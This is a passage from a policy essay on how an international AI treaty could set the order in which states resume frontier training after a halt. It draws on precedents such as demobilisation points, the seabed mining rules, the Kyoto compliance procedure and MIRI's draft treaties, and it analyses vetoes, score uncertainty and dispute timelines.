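The Army also had to protect the points system from exceptions. In the summer of 1945 the Secretary of the Interior, Harold Ickes, pressed it to release coal miners early because of a coal shortage. The War Department refused, fearing that every other industry would ask for the same and that the points would soon mean nothing. Ickes's request was reasonable, as would be a state's request to restart early to work on a medical emergency. The parties could let the technical body approve a particular training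 run for such a request, without changing any state's place in the order.

Claimants can also fake evidence that they supply themselves. After the First World War, the British Army gave priority for discharge to men who could show that a job was waiting for them, and some soon forged letters from employers. Mutinies broke out before Winston Churchill replaced the scheme with one based mainly on length of service, which the Army could check in its own records. A restart formula should rely on what inspectors can measure and give little weight to promises and plans.

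### Scores too close to separate

The Army could use a strict cut-off of 85 points because it kept lowering the number. By the end of 1945 the cut-off had fallen to 50, so a man who had narrowly missed an earlier one could expect to leave before long. In effect, soldiers left in cohorts, and states could resume training the same way. With equal weights and a first cut-off of 65, C, A and B would restart together, and E and D would follow when the technical body lowered the cut-off to 50.

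Cohorts also make sense because the scores are imprecise. Suppose each score has a standard error of 5 points, meaning that the measured figure will be within 5 points of the true one about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a weighted total is

5 × √(sum of the squared weights).

If three equally weighted scores each have an independent standard error of 5 points, the standard error of a state's weighted total is 5 × √(1/3), or about 2.9 points. The difference between two states' totals includes the errors in both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 4.1 points. Two truly equal states would differ by more than twice that, about 8 points, only about one time in twenty.

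Under equal weights, C leads B by 6.7 points, which is too small a gap to rank C, A and B reliably. E and D are only 3.3 points apart, so they can't be ranked reliably either. The 13.3-point gap between B and E is large enough to trust, so the formula puts C, A and B in the first cohort and E and D in the second. Any ranking within a cohort would mostly reflect noise.

The scores don't always separate states into clear groups. Under the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 weights, the margin is again about 8 points if population is known exactly. D has 71, C has 70 and B has 62, so B is within the margin of C but not of D. The parties need to agree on a rule for such cases in advance. They could put the state with the highest total in the first cohort, along with every state within 8 points of it, and then repeat the process with the remaining states. This would put D and C in the first cohort, B and E in the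 second, and A alone in the third.

B would be unhappy to miss the first cohort by a single point. No rule completely prevents such near misses, but they matter less when the intervals between cohorts are short. The problem is worse with thresholds. If D's true verification score is exactly 60 and its measured score is equally likely to be too high or too low, D will fail a threshold of 60 about half the time. A second measurement by different inspectors would be a cheap precaution for any state near the threshold.

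### The seabed rule that never ranked anyone

International law once contained a selection rule quite like the one a restart would need. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters under a new International Seabed Authority. The Convention also limited how much metal miners could produce there, so the Authority might have had to choose between qualified applicants. Annex III, Article 7 set out how it should choose. The Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) reprints the article.

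The Authority would have considered applications every four months. If it could approve them all without exceeding the limit, it had to do so. Otherwise it would have given priority to applicants that

- offered better assurance of performance, judged by their finances, technical ability and past work
- would bring the Authority money sooner
- had already invested the most in prospecting or exploration.

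The Authority also had to consider the need to give all states a chance to take part, whatever their economic system or location, and to prevent a monopoly. The article gave these criteria no weights and left the standards to rules that the Authority would write. All three grounds for priority favour rich and experienced miners, while the clause about opportunities for all works against that advantage, so the main argument over how to balance them would have come when the Authority wrote its rules.

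Under its best provision, an applicant that the Authority passed over in one period would have had priority in later periods until it received an authorisation. Without a clause like this, a low-scoring state can wait indefinitely. Suppose the technical body can supervise two new restarts every six months and uses equal weights. C and A go first. Six months later, two more states, F and G, qualify with totals of 75 and 72. On scores alone they would go next, and B, E and D would wait again. With priority for states already passed over, B and E go next, and D goes in the round after that.

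A gentler version would add 10 points for each round a state has waited. B would then have 76.7 and go next with F, while E would wait behind them. D, which starts with 50, would reach 100, the most a newcomer could score, after five rounds. This would limit D's wait, but the limit is quite long, and exceptionally strong newcomers could still go ahead of it for a while.

The Authority never ranked applicants under Article 7. In 1994, the year the convention came into force, the states revised the mining rules in a new agreement, and one sentence of it cancelled both the production limits and the selection rule (ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*). That sentence gives no reasons, but the connection seems clear. The Authority needed to choose between applicants mainly because the limits might leave room for only some of them, so without limits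 it had little need to choose. A restart agreement could specify from the start that its order applies only when more states qualify than the inspectors can supervise, and lapses once they can supervise everyone.

Waiting states should also gain priority only after they qualify. B failed to meet a verification threshold, so it hasn't been passed over in the sense of Article 7. If states could earn priority while failing the test, every state would apply on the first day and improve later. A state that qualified and then stopped meeting the threshold is a harder case. The seabed rules still in force handle a similar problem sensibly. A company that has explored an area gets preference when it applies to mine there, but the Authority can withdraw that preference if the company ignores written warnings to keep to its approved plan.

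## Who would set the order

Even if a formula determines the order, people have to write it and apply it. For example, an agreement might let every state with a verification score of at least 60 resume training on 1 January, and the others six months later. People would have to choose the threshold of 60, determine whether a borderline state scores 58 or 60, and announce which states may resume in January.

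Choosing the rule for ordering states is a political bargain, because any threshold or weight helps some states and hurts others. Certifying the facts takes inspectors and engineers. Declaring the order can be a formality if the rule and the facts allow only one result. But if the body that declares the order may refuse to do so, it can overrule both the people who wrote the rule and those who certified the facts.

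Under CITES, all the members voted on the conditions for selling ivory, the secretariat checked that countries had met them, and a smaller committee approved the sale. An AI agreement should also give these jobs to different bodies, because a body with two of them could use one to rig the outcome of the other. If the technical body that certified the scores also set the threshold, it could see that D had scored 58 and lower the threshold to 58. If a council of governments certified the scores as well as declaring the order, it could decide that a rival had scored 59.

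### Five possible deciders

The parties could write the order into the treaty, or leave some or all of the work to a small executive council, a technical body, a conference of all the parties or the UN Security Council.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Exposure to self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Years to write, no time to apply | Whatever the negotiators knew when they signed | High, since every party accepted it | High during the talks, low afterwards |
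| Small executive council | Days if its members agree, otherwise never | Borrowed from its staff | Low among states without a seat | Very high, since members set their own places |
| Technical body | Weeks | High | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Moderate, through appointments and budgets |
| Conference of all parties | Months | Low | High among small states, lower among great powers | Spread widely, but blocs can trade votes |
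| UN Security Council | Days if its permanent members agree | None of its own | Can bind states outside the agreement, but most states have no seat | Very high for its five permanent members |

The treaty text is the best place for the rule that sets the order, because governments can see what they are accepting. It can name a date for each state, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for battleships. Facts that will change are better left out of the text, since negotiators cannot know, for example, how many hidden chips a state will have five years later.

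A technical body is the obvious choice to certify those facts, but it would be poorly suited to weighing a large population against a weak safety record, because engineers have no special knowledge of that.

Unlike the other candidates, the Security Council can bind states that never signed the agreement. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. Russia has no developer near the frontier, so it could block everyone's restart while losing little itself, and demand something unrelated in return. India, the most populous state, has no veto. The Security Council would be more useful for enforcing an order that others had set.

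### What the MIRI drafts provide

Neither of MIRI's two draft treaties sets an order of resumption, but both create bodies that could. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs, copied from the agency that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The later draft, by Scher and colleagues, replaces this with a much smaller arrangement.

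| | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected by region for two years | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority; two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the head of the technical staff | By consensus, and either member can veto the technical body |
| Role of the other parties | A yearly conference with one vote each, which sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten council members | A review conference every three years, and a right to suggest amendments |
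| Who pays | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |

The earlier council would spend up to 24 hours seeking consensus on a change and then vote. A vote would require ten members present and pass by a majority of those voting, so six governments could overrule both the United States and China. They could, for example, put both countries last. The decision would be valid under the treaty, but the halt would end as soon as the two countries left.

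Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council partly on those grounds. They want its membership to reflect who has the power to make an agreement work, and they argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must approve changes. They expect the council may later admit other states with great power or special leverage over AI development.

Under the draft agreement, states could exceed the present limits in three ways. The technical body could propose higher thresholds for everyone or exempt an activity that its director-general considers safe, or the council could amend the agreement. Either council member could block any of these. Giving states different dates would probably need an amendment, because the thresholds now apply to everyone. The council must send all parties any proposed amendment and the reasons for it, but the amendment takes effect once the council's members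 agree.

A restart date might not be enough for a country's companies to start training. If American and Chinese inspectors still had to approve each monitored run after the limits rose, a French or American company would need China's approval for each run even after its country's date had arrived.

The director-general can act alone only to change the FLOP thresholds, and only when waiting would create a security risk. The change takes effect at once and can last thirty days before the council has to approve it. This power makes sense for tightening a limit but should not extend to loosening one, because a state with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in those thirty days and would keep the model after the old limit came back.

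The same two governments would strongly influence which facts are established. They would fund the technical body, appoint its director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and have the power to dismiss the director-general. A director-general who wanted a second term would have to keep both governments content, so a single longer term would be better. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so either member could block one on its own territory.

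The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run its own verification effort, and by requiring the technical body to pass them everything it learns, unfiltered. Other parties have no such right, although the council can invite some of them to closed discussions and show them the relevant evidence. A state in the second cohort might therefore have to accept its score without seeing the evidence behind its rivals' scores.

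### Why two vetoes point to a joint start

If the council's two members, the United States and China, can't agree, Scher and colleagues would have the halt continue. An order can therefore pass only if both countries prefer it to a longer halt.

Let g be what each country gains if both restart on the same day instead of continuing the halt. Let h be what a head start adds for the country that gets it, and l what the other country loses by waiting.

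| Decision | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| The halt continues | 0 | 0 |
| Both restart together | g | g |
| The United States goes first | g + h | g − l |
| China goes first | g − l | g + h |

Suppose g is 10, h is 12 and l is 15. If the United States goes first, it gains 22 and China loses 5, so China vetoes. The United States vetoes the reverse for the same reason. A joint start gives each 10, so it is the only way to restart that can pass.

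This depends on l being larger than g. If the interval were so short that the loss from waiting were only 4, China would gain 6 by going second and might accept, because a continued halt would gain it nothing. The United States could then insist on going first and leave China to choose between going second and continuing the halt, and China could do the same. The vetoes would no longer determine which of the three orders was chosen, so the two governments would have to bargain. A joint start would still be the most likely outcome, because neither leader would have to explain at home why the rival went first.

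The United States might try to buy first place. A joint start is worth 2g to the two countries together, and an American head start is worth

(g + h) + (g − l) = 2g + h − l.

A payment can leave both states better off than a joint start only if a head start helps the leader more than it hurts the follower (h > l). In the example, the total falls from 20 to 17, so no payment would work. Between military rivals, l is probably larger, because each fears falling behind more than it values being ahead.

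The model uses the same g for both countries, but their values probably differ. A halt preserves the American lead, while a common ceiling at the level of the best existing AI model would mostly benefit China, so the United States might prefer to keep the halt. Giving both countries a veto therefore leads to a shared date, but they would still have to agree on a ceiling that benefited both. They could announce at the start when the ceiling would rise above the level the United States had already reached.

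Adding members to a council that works by consensus makes agreement harder. If each member independently had an 80% chance of accepting a proposed order, a council of two would agree 64% of the time, a council of five 33%, and a council of fifteen less than 4%. The real figures would differ because governments influence one another, but each new member is another government that can demand a place in the first cohort.

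### What this means for everyone else

The United States and China have a reason to end the halt for themselves, but once they have resumed training, they have much less reason to end it for other states.

France's date, for example, would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Beijing could withhold it until Washington made some concession, and Washington could do the same to a partner of China's. They might agree to admit one partner of each at a time. They might also both prefer to have no other competitors, in which case the later cohorts would never start, even though nobody had broken the agreement.

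A state waiting for its turn to resume training could not easily leave the agreement in protest. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. If the state then tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could still use sanctions, sabotage or even military force. A state's bargaining power is therefore greatest before it signs, especially if it makes advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

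It could use that power to change what happens when the council disagrees. Suppose the treaty says that C and D will restart on 1 July if they pass their inspections, unless the council agrees by consensus to delay them. A single member could then block a delay to C's restart, whereas under the present draft a single member can block the restart itself.

Letting restart dates take effect by default is dangerous if the first restarts go badly, so the technical body could have the power to suspend all later restarts for, say, sixty days when it finds evidence of a new danger. A longer suspension would need the council's agreement. Sixty days would give inspectors time to investigate without letting a rival turn the suspension into a permanent halt.

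The waiting states would also need protection against amendments. Under the later MIRI draft, the two council members could change the dates whenever they agreed, even if the dates were written into the treaty. A clause barring anyone from postponing a state's date without its consent, except on those safety grounds, would make the promise more reliable. The two strongest parties could still ignore the clause, but only by openly breaking the treaty.

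### A body that proposes and parties that decide

Finke would instead have a new organisation propose the conditions for loosening the limits, which would take effect only if the parties accepted them. He doesn't want the organisation to decide alone, because governments differ widely in how much they worry about AI, so some would find its conditions too lax and others too strict.

In his scenario, the parties are China and the 32 members of NATO. If unanimous agreement seemed too unlikely, he would let the treaty name a smaller group whose agreement was enough. The choice of that group would then matter more than almost anything else in the treaty. A group of only the United States and China would be close to MIRI's executive council.

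Finke also considers a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any loosening of the limits. If governments asked the council how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, they might reject the answer, since they could weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently or accept more risk. They would also see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems the governments had listed in advance.

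The same approach would suit the order of resumption. The technical body should receive as many questions as possible that have numerical answers inspectors from both sides can check, such as how many of the twenty staged violations D's monitors detected within a day. Which state should go first is a question about fairness and power as well as safety, and experts from rival countries would probably answer it much as their governments would.

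Even a body that only proposes an order can have a lot of power if the parties may accept or reject the proposal but not change it, and rejection prolongs the halt. In the earlier example with a short interval, the organisation could propose that the United States go first, and China would accept because 6 is better than nothing. It could equally propose a joint start or put China first. The treaty should therefore fix the rule for choosing the order before the organisation starts work, or require it to offer several orders.

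### Plan A and bargaining by phone

Plan A doesn't have a council with voting rules. A critic of the AI Futures Project argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan describes only half a deal. It explains how the United States and China would see each other's computing and how each could destroy the other's data centres, though it would lose its own too. The plan includes almost nothing on how they would decide what to allow.

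The critic points to a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think such models are fine, but American regulators want to ban them. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. Under the plan, bans would generally cover practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe.

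The critic objects that this leaves out the main thing international agreements provide, a narrower and more predictable way to settle disputes than a contest of strength. A government would hesitate to make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing what steps would come between a dispute and the destruction of its data centres. There is also little reason to expect a contest of strength to produce wise decisions about AI. The critic suspects that the omission is no accident, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would let other countries break a tie.

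One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. The author offered to adopt a better procedure if the critic suggested one, and argued that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing.

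The author is probably right about the comparison with today, when neither government can see what the other is training. But the critic's objection matters a great deal for a restart. Plan A has companies pause again in the mid-2030s. If one government then thinks the pause has lasted long enough and the other disagrees, they need to know whether it continues while they argue. Under MIRI's draft, the limits would stay in place. Plan A could adopt the same rule in one sentence, and neither country would have to give anyone else a casting vote.

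Another commenter feared for countries outside the agreement, because the leading governments and companies could shape any plan to give themselves more power and everyone else less. A defender of Plan A replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. That is true, but it would do little to reassure a state still waiting to resume training.

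### How the IAEA's board picks the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already selects some of its board of governors by capability. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing board must choose the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" for the next one. If any of eight regions has none of those ten, the board adds that region's most advanced member state. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites the regional rule as a precedent for its own council, but attributes it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than the Statute.

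The governors have to judge which states are "most advanced" without agreed weights for reactors, research and fuel production, and some of them are judging their own claim to stay on the board. The task is manageable partly because they have to choose only the top ten states and don't have to rank them. The hard choice is between the tenth state and the eleventh, and even the eleventh gets a seat if it is the most advanced in a region that has none of the ten.

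The rule would work less well for an order of resumption, which may have to rank states first, second and third. The stakes are also much higher, because a state with a late restart date may fall years behind, whereas a state that loses a board seat loses some influence but can keep running its reactors. If a council of governments had to decide which states were "most advanced" in AI, each member would have a strong incentive to choose its own.

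The IAEA's regional rule would be more useful for choosing a council. An AI agreement could give a seat to the state in each region with the most capable developers, adding members besides the United States and China without admitting every state. To avoid too many vetoes, the regional members could decide the dates of the later cohorts by majority vote, while the United States and China kept their vetoes over their own dates.

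### What exists at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have created nothing that could set an order or certify a state's readiness. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade talks. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

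The United States and China use different names for what they are discussing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese statement refers to AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November".

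The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the incident channel as a way for the US or China to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. In mid-November, the channel was still mostly an idea. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

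Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Eight days later, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

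The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China would keep talking to the United States directly. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington would probably prefer a council of the two countries to a conference of all parties. Beijing might also accept such a council, but it would have to explain to the many governments it has courted at the UN why they had no vote.

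Nobody can yet certify the facts for both sides. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it assesses existing research and has no inspectors. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 have the skills to compare models, but they belong to governments that would be competing for places in the order, and they have no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

The incident channel could still help set a later order. The two governments could agree on what counts as an incident and keep a joint log of when each incident happened and when the warning arrived. The log would show how candid each had been with the other, and a technical body could use it to judge safety records. Other states could ask to join the log long before anyone agreed to a halt.

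## Resolving disputes over a state's place

A shared log of incidents would prevent some disputes. But a state that must wait another six months because it scored 58 when it needed 60 will still object, and so will a state that thinks its rival's 61 was too generous. Some states will be training while others wait for a ruling, so the procedure has to be quick as well as fair.

### Four kinds of dispute

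A state may contest its own score or a rival's, or accept the scores but disagree about what a criterion means. Once a state has resumed training, others may accuse it of breaking the rules.

| Dispute | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| A state contests its own score | D scores 58 on verification and thinks the inspectors made a mistake | A second team of inspectors, who measure again |
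| A state contests a rival's score | A suspects that B has hidden 5,000 chips | A panel of technical experts from other countries |
| States disagree about a criterion | Do chips that a French company keeps in Brazil count as France's? | Arbitrators with legal training |
| Others accuse a state of a breach after it restarts | B may train up to 10^25 FLOP, and A believes it has used 3×10^25 | Experts to establish the facts, then a political council to choose the response |

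When a state contests its own score, the technical body should average the old and new results, because a state that could keep its best result would eventually pass by luck. Suppose state D's true score is 55, the threshold is 60, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 5 points. D has a 16% chance of passing one test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of three. Averaging the three results lowers D's chance to 4%.

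Challenges to a rival's score are harder to handle, because the challenger can't see most of the evidence and may gain from the delay even if the challenge is wrong. A panel could examine the evidence in confidence and tell the challenger only whether the score stands. Several environmental treaties let one member bring a complaint about another, but governments seldom do so. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* looks for the causes in governments' attitudes to such complaints and in the design of the procedures. States waiting to resume training would probably be less reluctant to complain, since delaying a rival by two months could be very valuable.

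A ruling on what a criterion means can change several states' scores at once, so every state should be able to put its case to the arbitrators. The ruling should apply only to states that have not yet restarted training. Otherwise, a state could use a dispute over a definition to stop training that another state had begun in good faith.

Governments would have to carry out any sanctions for a breach, so they should choose the response once experts have established the facts.

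States will also try to get the forum that suits them by how they describe the dispute. A state with a poor score will argue that the criterion is unclear, and a state that wants to delay a rival will call the rival's low score a breach. A neutral party should therefore decide which forum hears each case.

### How countries qualified to trade under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, has the closest precedent for most of this. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 and let them trade emission credits. A country that undercounted its emissions could sell credits it needed to cover its actual emissions, so each country had to qualify before it could trade. To qualify, a country needed, among other things, a reliable national system for estimating emissions and a registry to track its credits.

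Under the emissions trading rules published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), a country automatically qualified to trade 16 months after it reported how it would account for its emissions, unless a body called the enforcement branch found that it fell short. It could qualify sooner if the branch decided that there was no problem to pursue. It then kept its right to trade unless the branch suspended that right. Admission required no vote, so a rival couldn't keep a country out by refusing to vote.

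UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) sets out how the enforcement branch worked. Its ten members needed legal experience and served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. If they couldn't reach consensus, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest. An AI panel could use the same voting rule to stop either American or Chinese allies from outvoting the other side.

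Expert reviewers, or any country with supporting information, could raise a problem. For disputes over eligibility, the branch followed an expedited timetable:

1. It had two weeks to throw out questions that were trivial or lacked evidence.
2. It had up to six weeks to reach a preliminary finding. In that time the country could submit written arguments and ask for a hearing, normally in public.
3. The country had four weeks to reply.
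4. The branch had two weeks to make its final decision and give reasons.

That comes to 14 weeks, compared with about 35 under the ordinary procedure. A suspended country could ask for its eligibility back at any time, either through the expert reviewers or directly. If the reviewers reported that the country had solved the problem, the branch had to restore its eligibility unless the branch itself still saw a problem.

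A country could appeal only if it believed it had been denied due process, and its appeal went to the conference of all the parties. Three-quarters of the parties voting could override the branch, but the case then went back to it for a new decision. The original ruling stood in the meantime.

Greece was the first country the branch suspended, according to The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading*. Its problem arose from a change of staff in 2007, when responsibility for preparing its emissions inventory moved from a contractor to the environment ministry, and part of it then moved to another contractor. The expert reviewers had been unable to meet the new team, and an inventory due in April 2007 arrived in November. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the committee received the question on 31 December 2007,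 the branch held a hearing in early March, and it suspended Greece on 17 April 2008. Greece had delivered its next inventory on time, but the branch ruled that this alone did not prove the system worked and asked for a review inside the country.

The reviewers reported on 17 October that the new system was working. Greece asked for reinstatement ten days later, and UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) restored its eligibility on 13 November. Canada went through the same procedure without being suspended. The committee received a question about Canada's registry in April 2008, and the branch dropped the case in June, the day after a hearing.

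Croatia interpreted an earlier decision under the climate convention as entitling it to more credits than the expert reviewers had calculated. The branch disagreed and suspended Croatia on 26 November 2009. Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010, alleging "denial of due process" in a submission published by UNFCCC (2010). The parties discussed the appeal in Cancún that December but couldn't finish, and asked the secretariat to explain what the appeal rules required.

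In September 2011, UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011) concluded that a country could appeal against an unfair procedure but apparently not against the substance of a ruling. It did not settle whether eligibility rulings could be appealed at all, since the rule covered decisions "relating to" emissions targets. Croatia had already withdrawn its appeal on 4 August. It later accepted the reviewers' figures, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012). It could trade again from 8 February 2012, and UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012) gives the time to the second.

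Two later cases resembled Greece's. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* and *Non-compliance Procedure of Lithuania under the Kyoto Protocol* describe weaknesses in the two countries' national systems.

| Country | Suspended | Restored | Length of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
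| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10½ months |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

The countries that had to repair a system were reinstated within a year. Croatia took more than twice as long, although in the end it only had to accept a number. Its appeal stayed open for nearly 19 months, partly because it went to a conference of governments that met once a year and had never heard an appeal before. In an order of resumption, a delay that long could set a state back by more than the gap between first and last place, so the parties should agree in advance who hears appeals, on what grounds and by when.

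Kyoto's stakes were also much lower. A suspended country lost access to a market and paid no fine. A state that can't restart training may fear for its security, and it has more reason to ignore the ruling.

### Who has to object

The rule for adopting a ruling can also protect it or allow governments to block it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) sends complaints between its members to panels of trade experts. A panel's ruling takes effect unless every member objects, including the winner, so in practice governments can't vote it down. The critic of the AI Futures Project cites the WTO as having the kind of procedure that Plan A lacks.

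But the losing country can appeal, and the ruling doesn't take effect until the appeal is decided. Every member must consent to the appointment of new judges to the appeals body. The United States withheld its consent, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A losing country can therefore delay a ruling indefinitely by appealing.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a ruling stayed in force during an appeal, so Croatia gained nothing from the delay when it appealed. An AI agreement could do the same. It could also keep judges in office until their successors arrived, so that no government could empty the court by blocking appointments.

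The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar default for its short-notice "challenge inspections". They go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the rule is untested.

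*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* and MIRI's later draft reverse the default by requiring the council's approval before an inspection.

| Decision | If the members do nothing | To change that |
|---|---|---|
| WTO panel ruling | It takes effect | Every member must object |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 council members must object |
| Challenge inspection, earlier MIRI draft | It doesn't happen | A majority of the 15-member council must approve |
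| Challenge inspection, later MIRI draft | It doesn't happen | The United States and China must both approve |

The chemical weapons rule looks best for disputes over a state's place in the order. It would protect an expert panel's finding from one hostile government, but a very large majority could still correct an obvious mistake.

Punishing a breach should take more agreement than finding the facts, as it did when the chemical weapons council acted against Syria. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. The council then voted 29 to 3 to act, with nine abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That was one vote more than the two-thirds majority it normally needs, which is 28 of its 41 members. Under a consensus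 rule, any of the three opponents could have blocked the decision. HSToday reports that the council gave Syria 90 days to complete a set of measures, after which it would recommend action by the conference of all members if Syria failed to comply.

A state accused of exceeding its ceiling could go through the same stages, but 90 days is too long when a training run may take a month. Scher and colleagues propose a much faster procedure in the later MIRI draft. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies that party and the executive council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is half the maximum time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation.

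If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help. The council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. It can also order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

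If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The drafters set deadlines of hours and days, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before taking such actions on their own.

The early steps would suit a dispute over a state's score well, because a question, a prompt answer and a technical meeting take little effort. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's own decision, so a case could still stall at that stage.

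### What happens while a dispute is pending

While a panel considers a challenge to a state's place, that state could wait alone, wait along with every state behind it, or restart provisionally. Suppose five states are due to restart in turn, and someone challenges each of the last four just before its date. Each challenge takes 60 days to resolve, and all four fail.

| Place in the order | Delay if the whole queue waits | Delay if only the contested state waits | Delay with a provisional restart |
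|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 60 days | 60 days | none |
| 3 | 120 days | 60 days | none |
| 4 | 180 days | 60 days | none |
| 5 | 240 days | 60 days | none |

If the whole queue waits, the delays add up. With n states and challenges of D days, the last state loses

D × (n − 1) days,

which is 60 × 4 = 240. The state in first place trains throughout. At the recent pace, 240 days are worth about 9 points on Epoch AI's capability index, slightly more than the usual American lead over China. That state would have the best reason to bring the challenges.

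Making only the contested state wait is much fairer to the others. With six months between restarts, a 60-day delay doesn't change the order. But if the other four states each challenged the same state, one after another, that state would lose 240 days and fall behind the next in line.

A provisional restart does the contested state no harm, but it may be impossible to undo. A state with 10,000 H100s needs 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so it could finish two in 60 days and then lose the case. The parties could reduce this risk by holding the state to a provisional ceiling below the level of models that people have already tested. But if the dispute is about whether outsiders can check the state's chips, the state should wait, because nobody could confirm that it had kept to the ceiling.

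Earlier challenges would remove most of the delay. The technical body could publish each state's score 180 days before its restart date and give other states 30 days to object. A panel would hear all the objections together and rule within 14 weeks, as under Kyoto's expedited procedure. The ruling would then come at least 52 days before the restart date. Even the Greek case, which took 108 days from the question to the suspension, would have finished in time.

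If the panel missed its deadline, the technical body's score should stand, so that a challenger couldn't win by dragging out the case. The countdown to the deadline would have to pause whenever the state whose score was challenged refused access, or that state could keep its score by delaying.

Important evidence may still arrive late, for instance from a whistleblower. The panel could then make the contested state wait for up to 60 days while the rest of the queue moved on. To prevent repeated delays, each challenger could bring only one late challenge per restart, and the panel would hear overlapping challenges together.

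Failed challenges should also cost something. Let v be what the delay is worth to the challenger, q the chance that the challenge succeeds, and c the cost if it fails. A state that only wants to delay its rival will hold back if

(1 − q) × c > v.

In the earlier example, restarting was worth $100 billion to state C and each half-year of delay reduced that value by a tenth, so a 60-day delay would cost C about $3.4 billion. If a rival gained the same amount and its challenge had a 5% chance of success, the penalty would need to exceed $3.6 billion. A fine that large would deter poor states with good objections, and a rich state might refuse to pay it.

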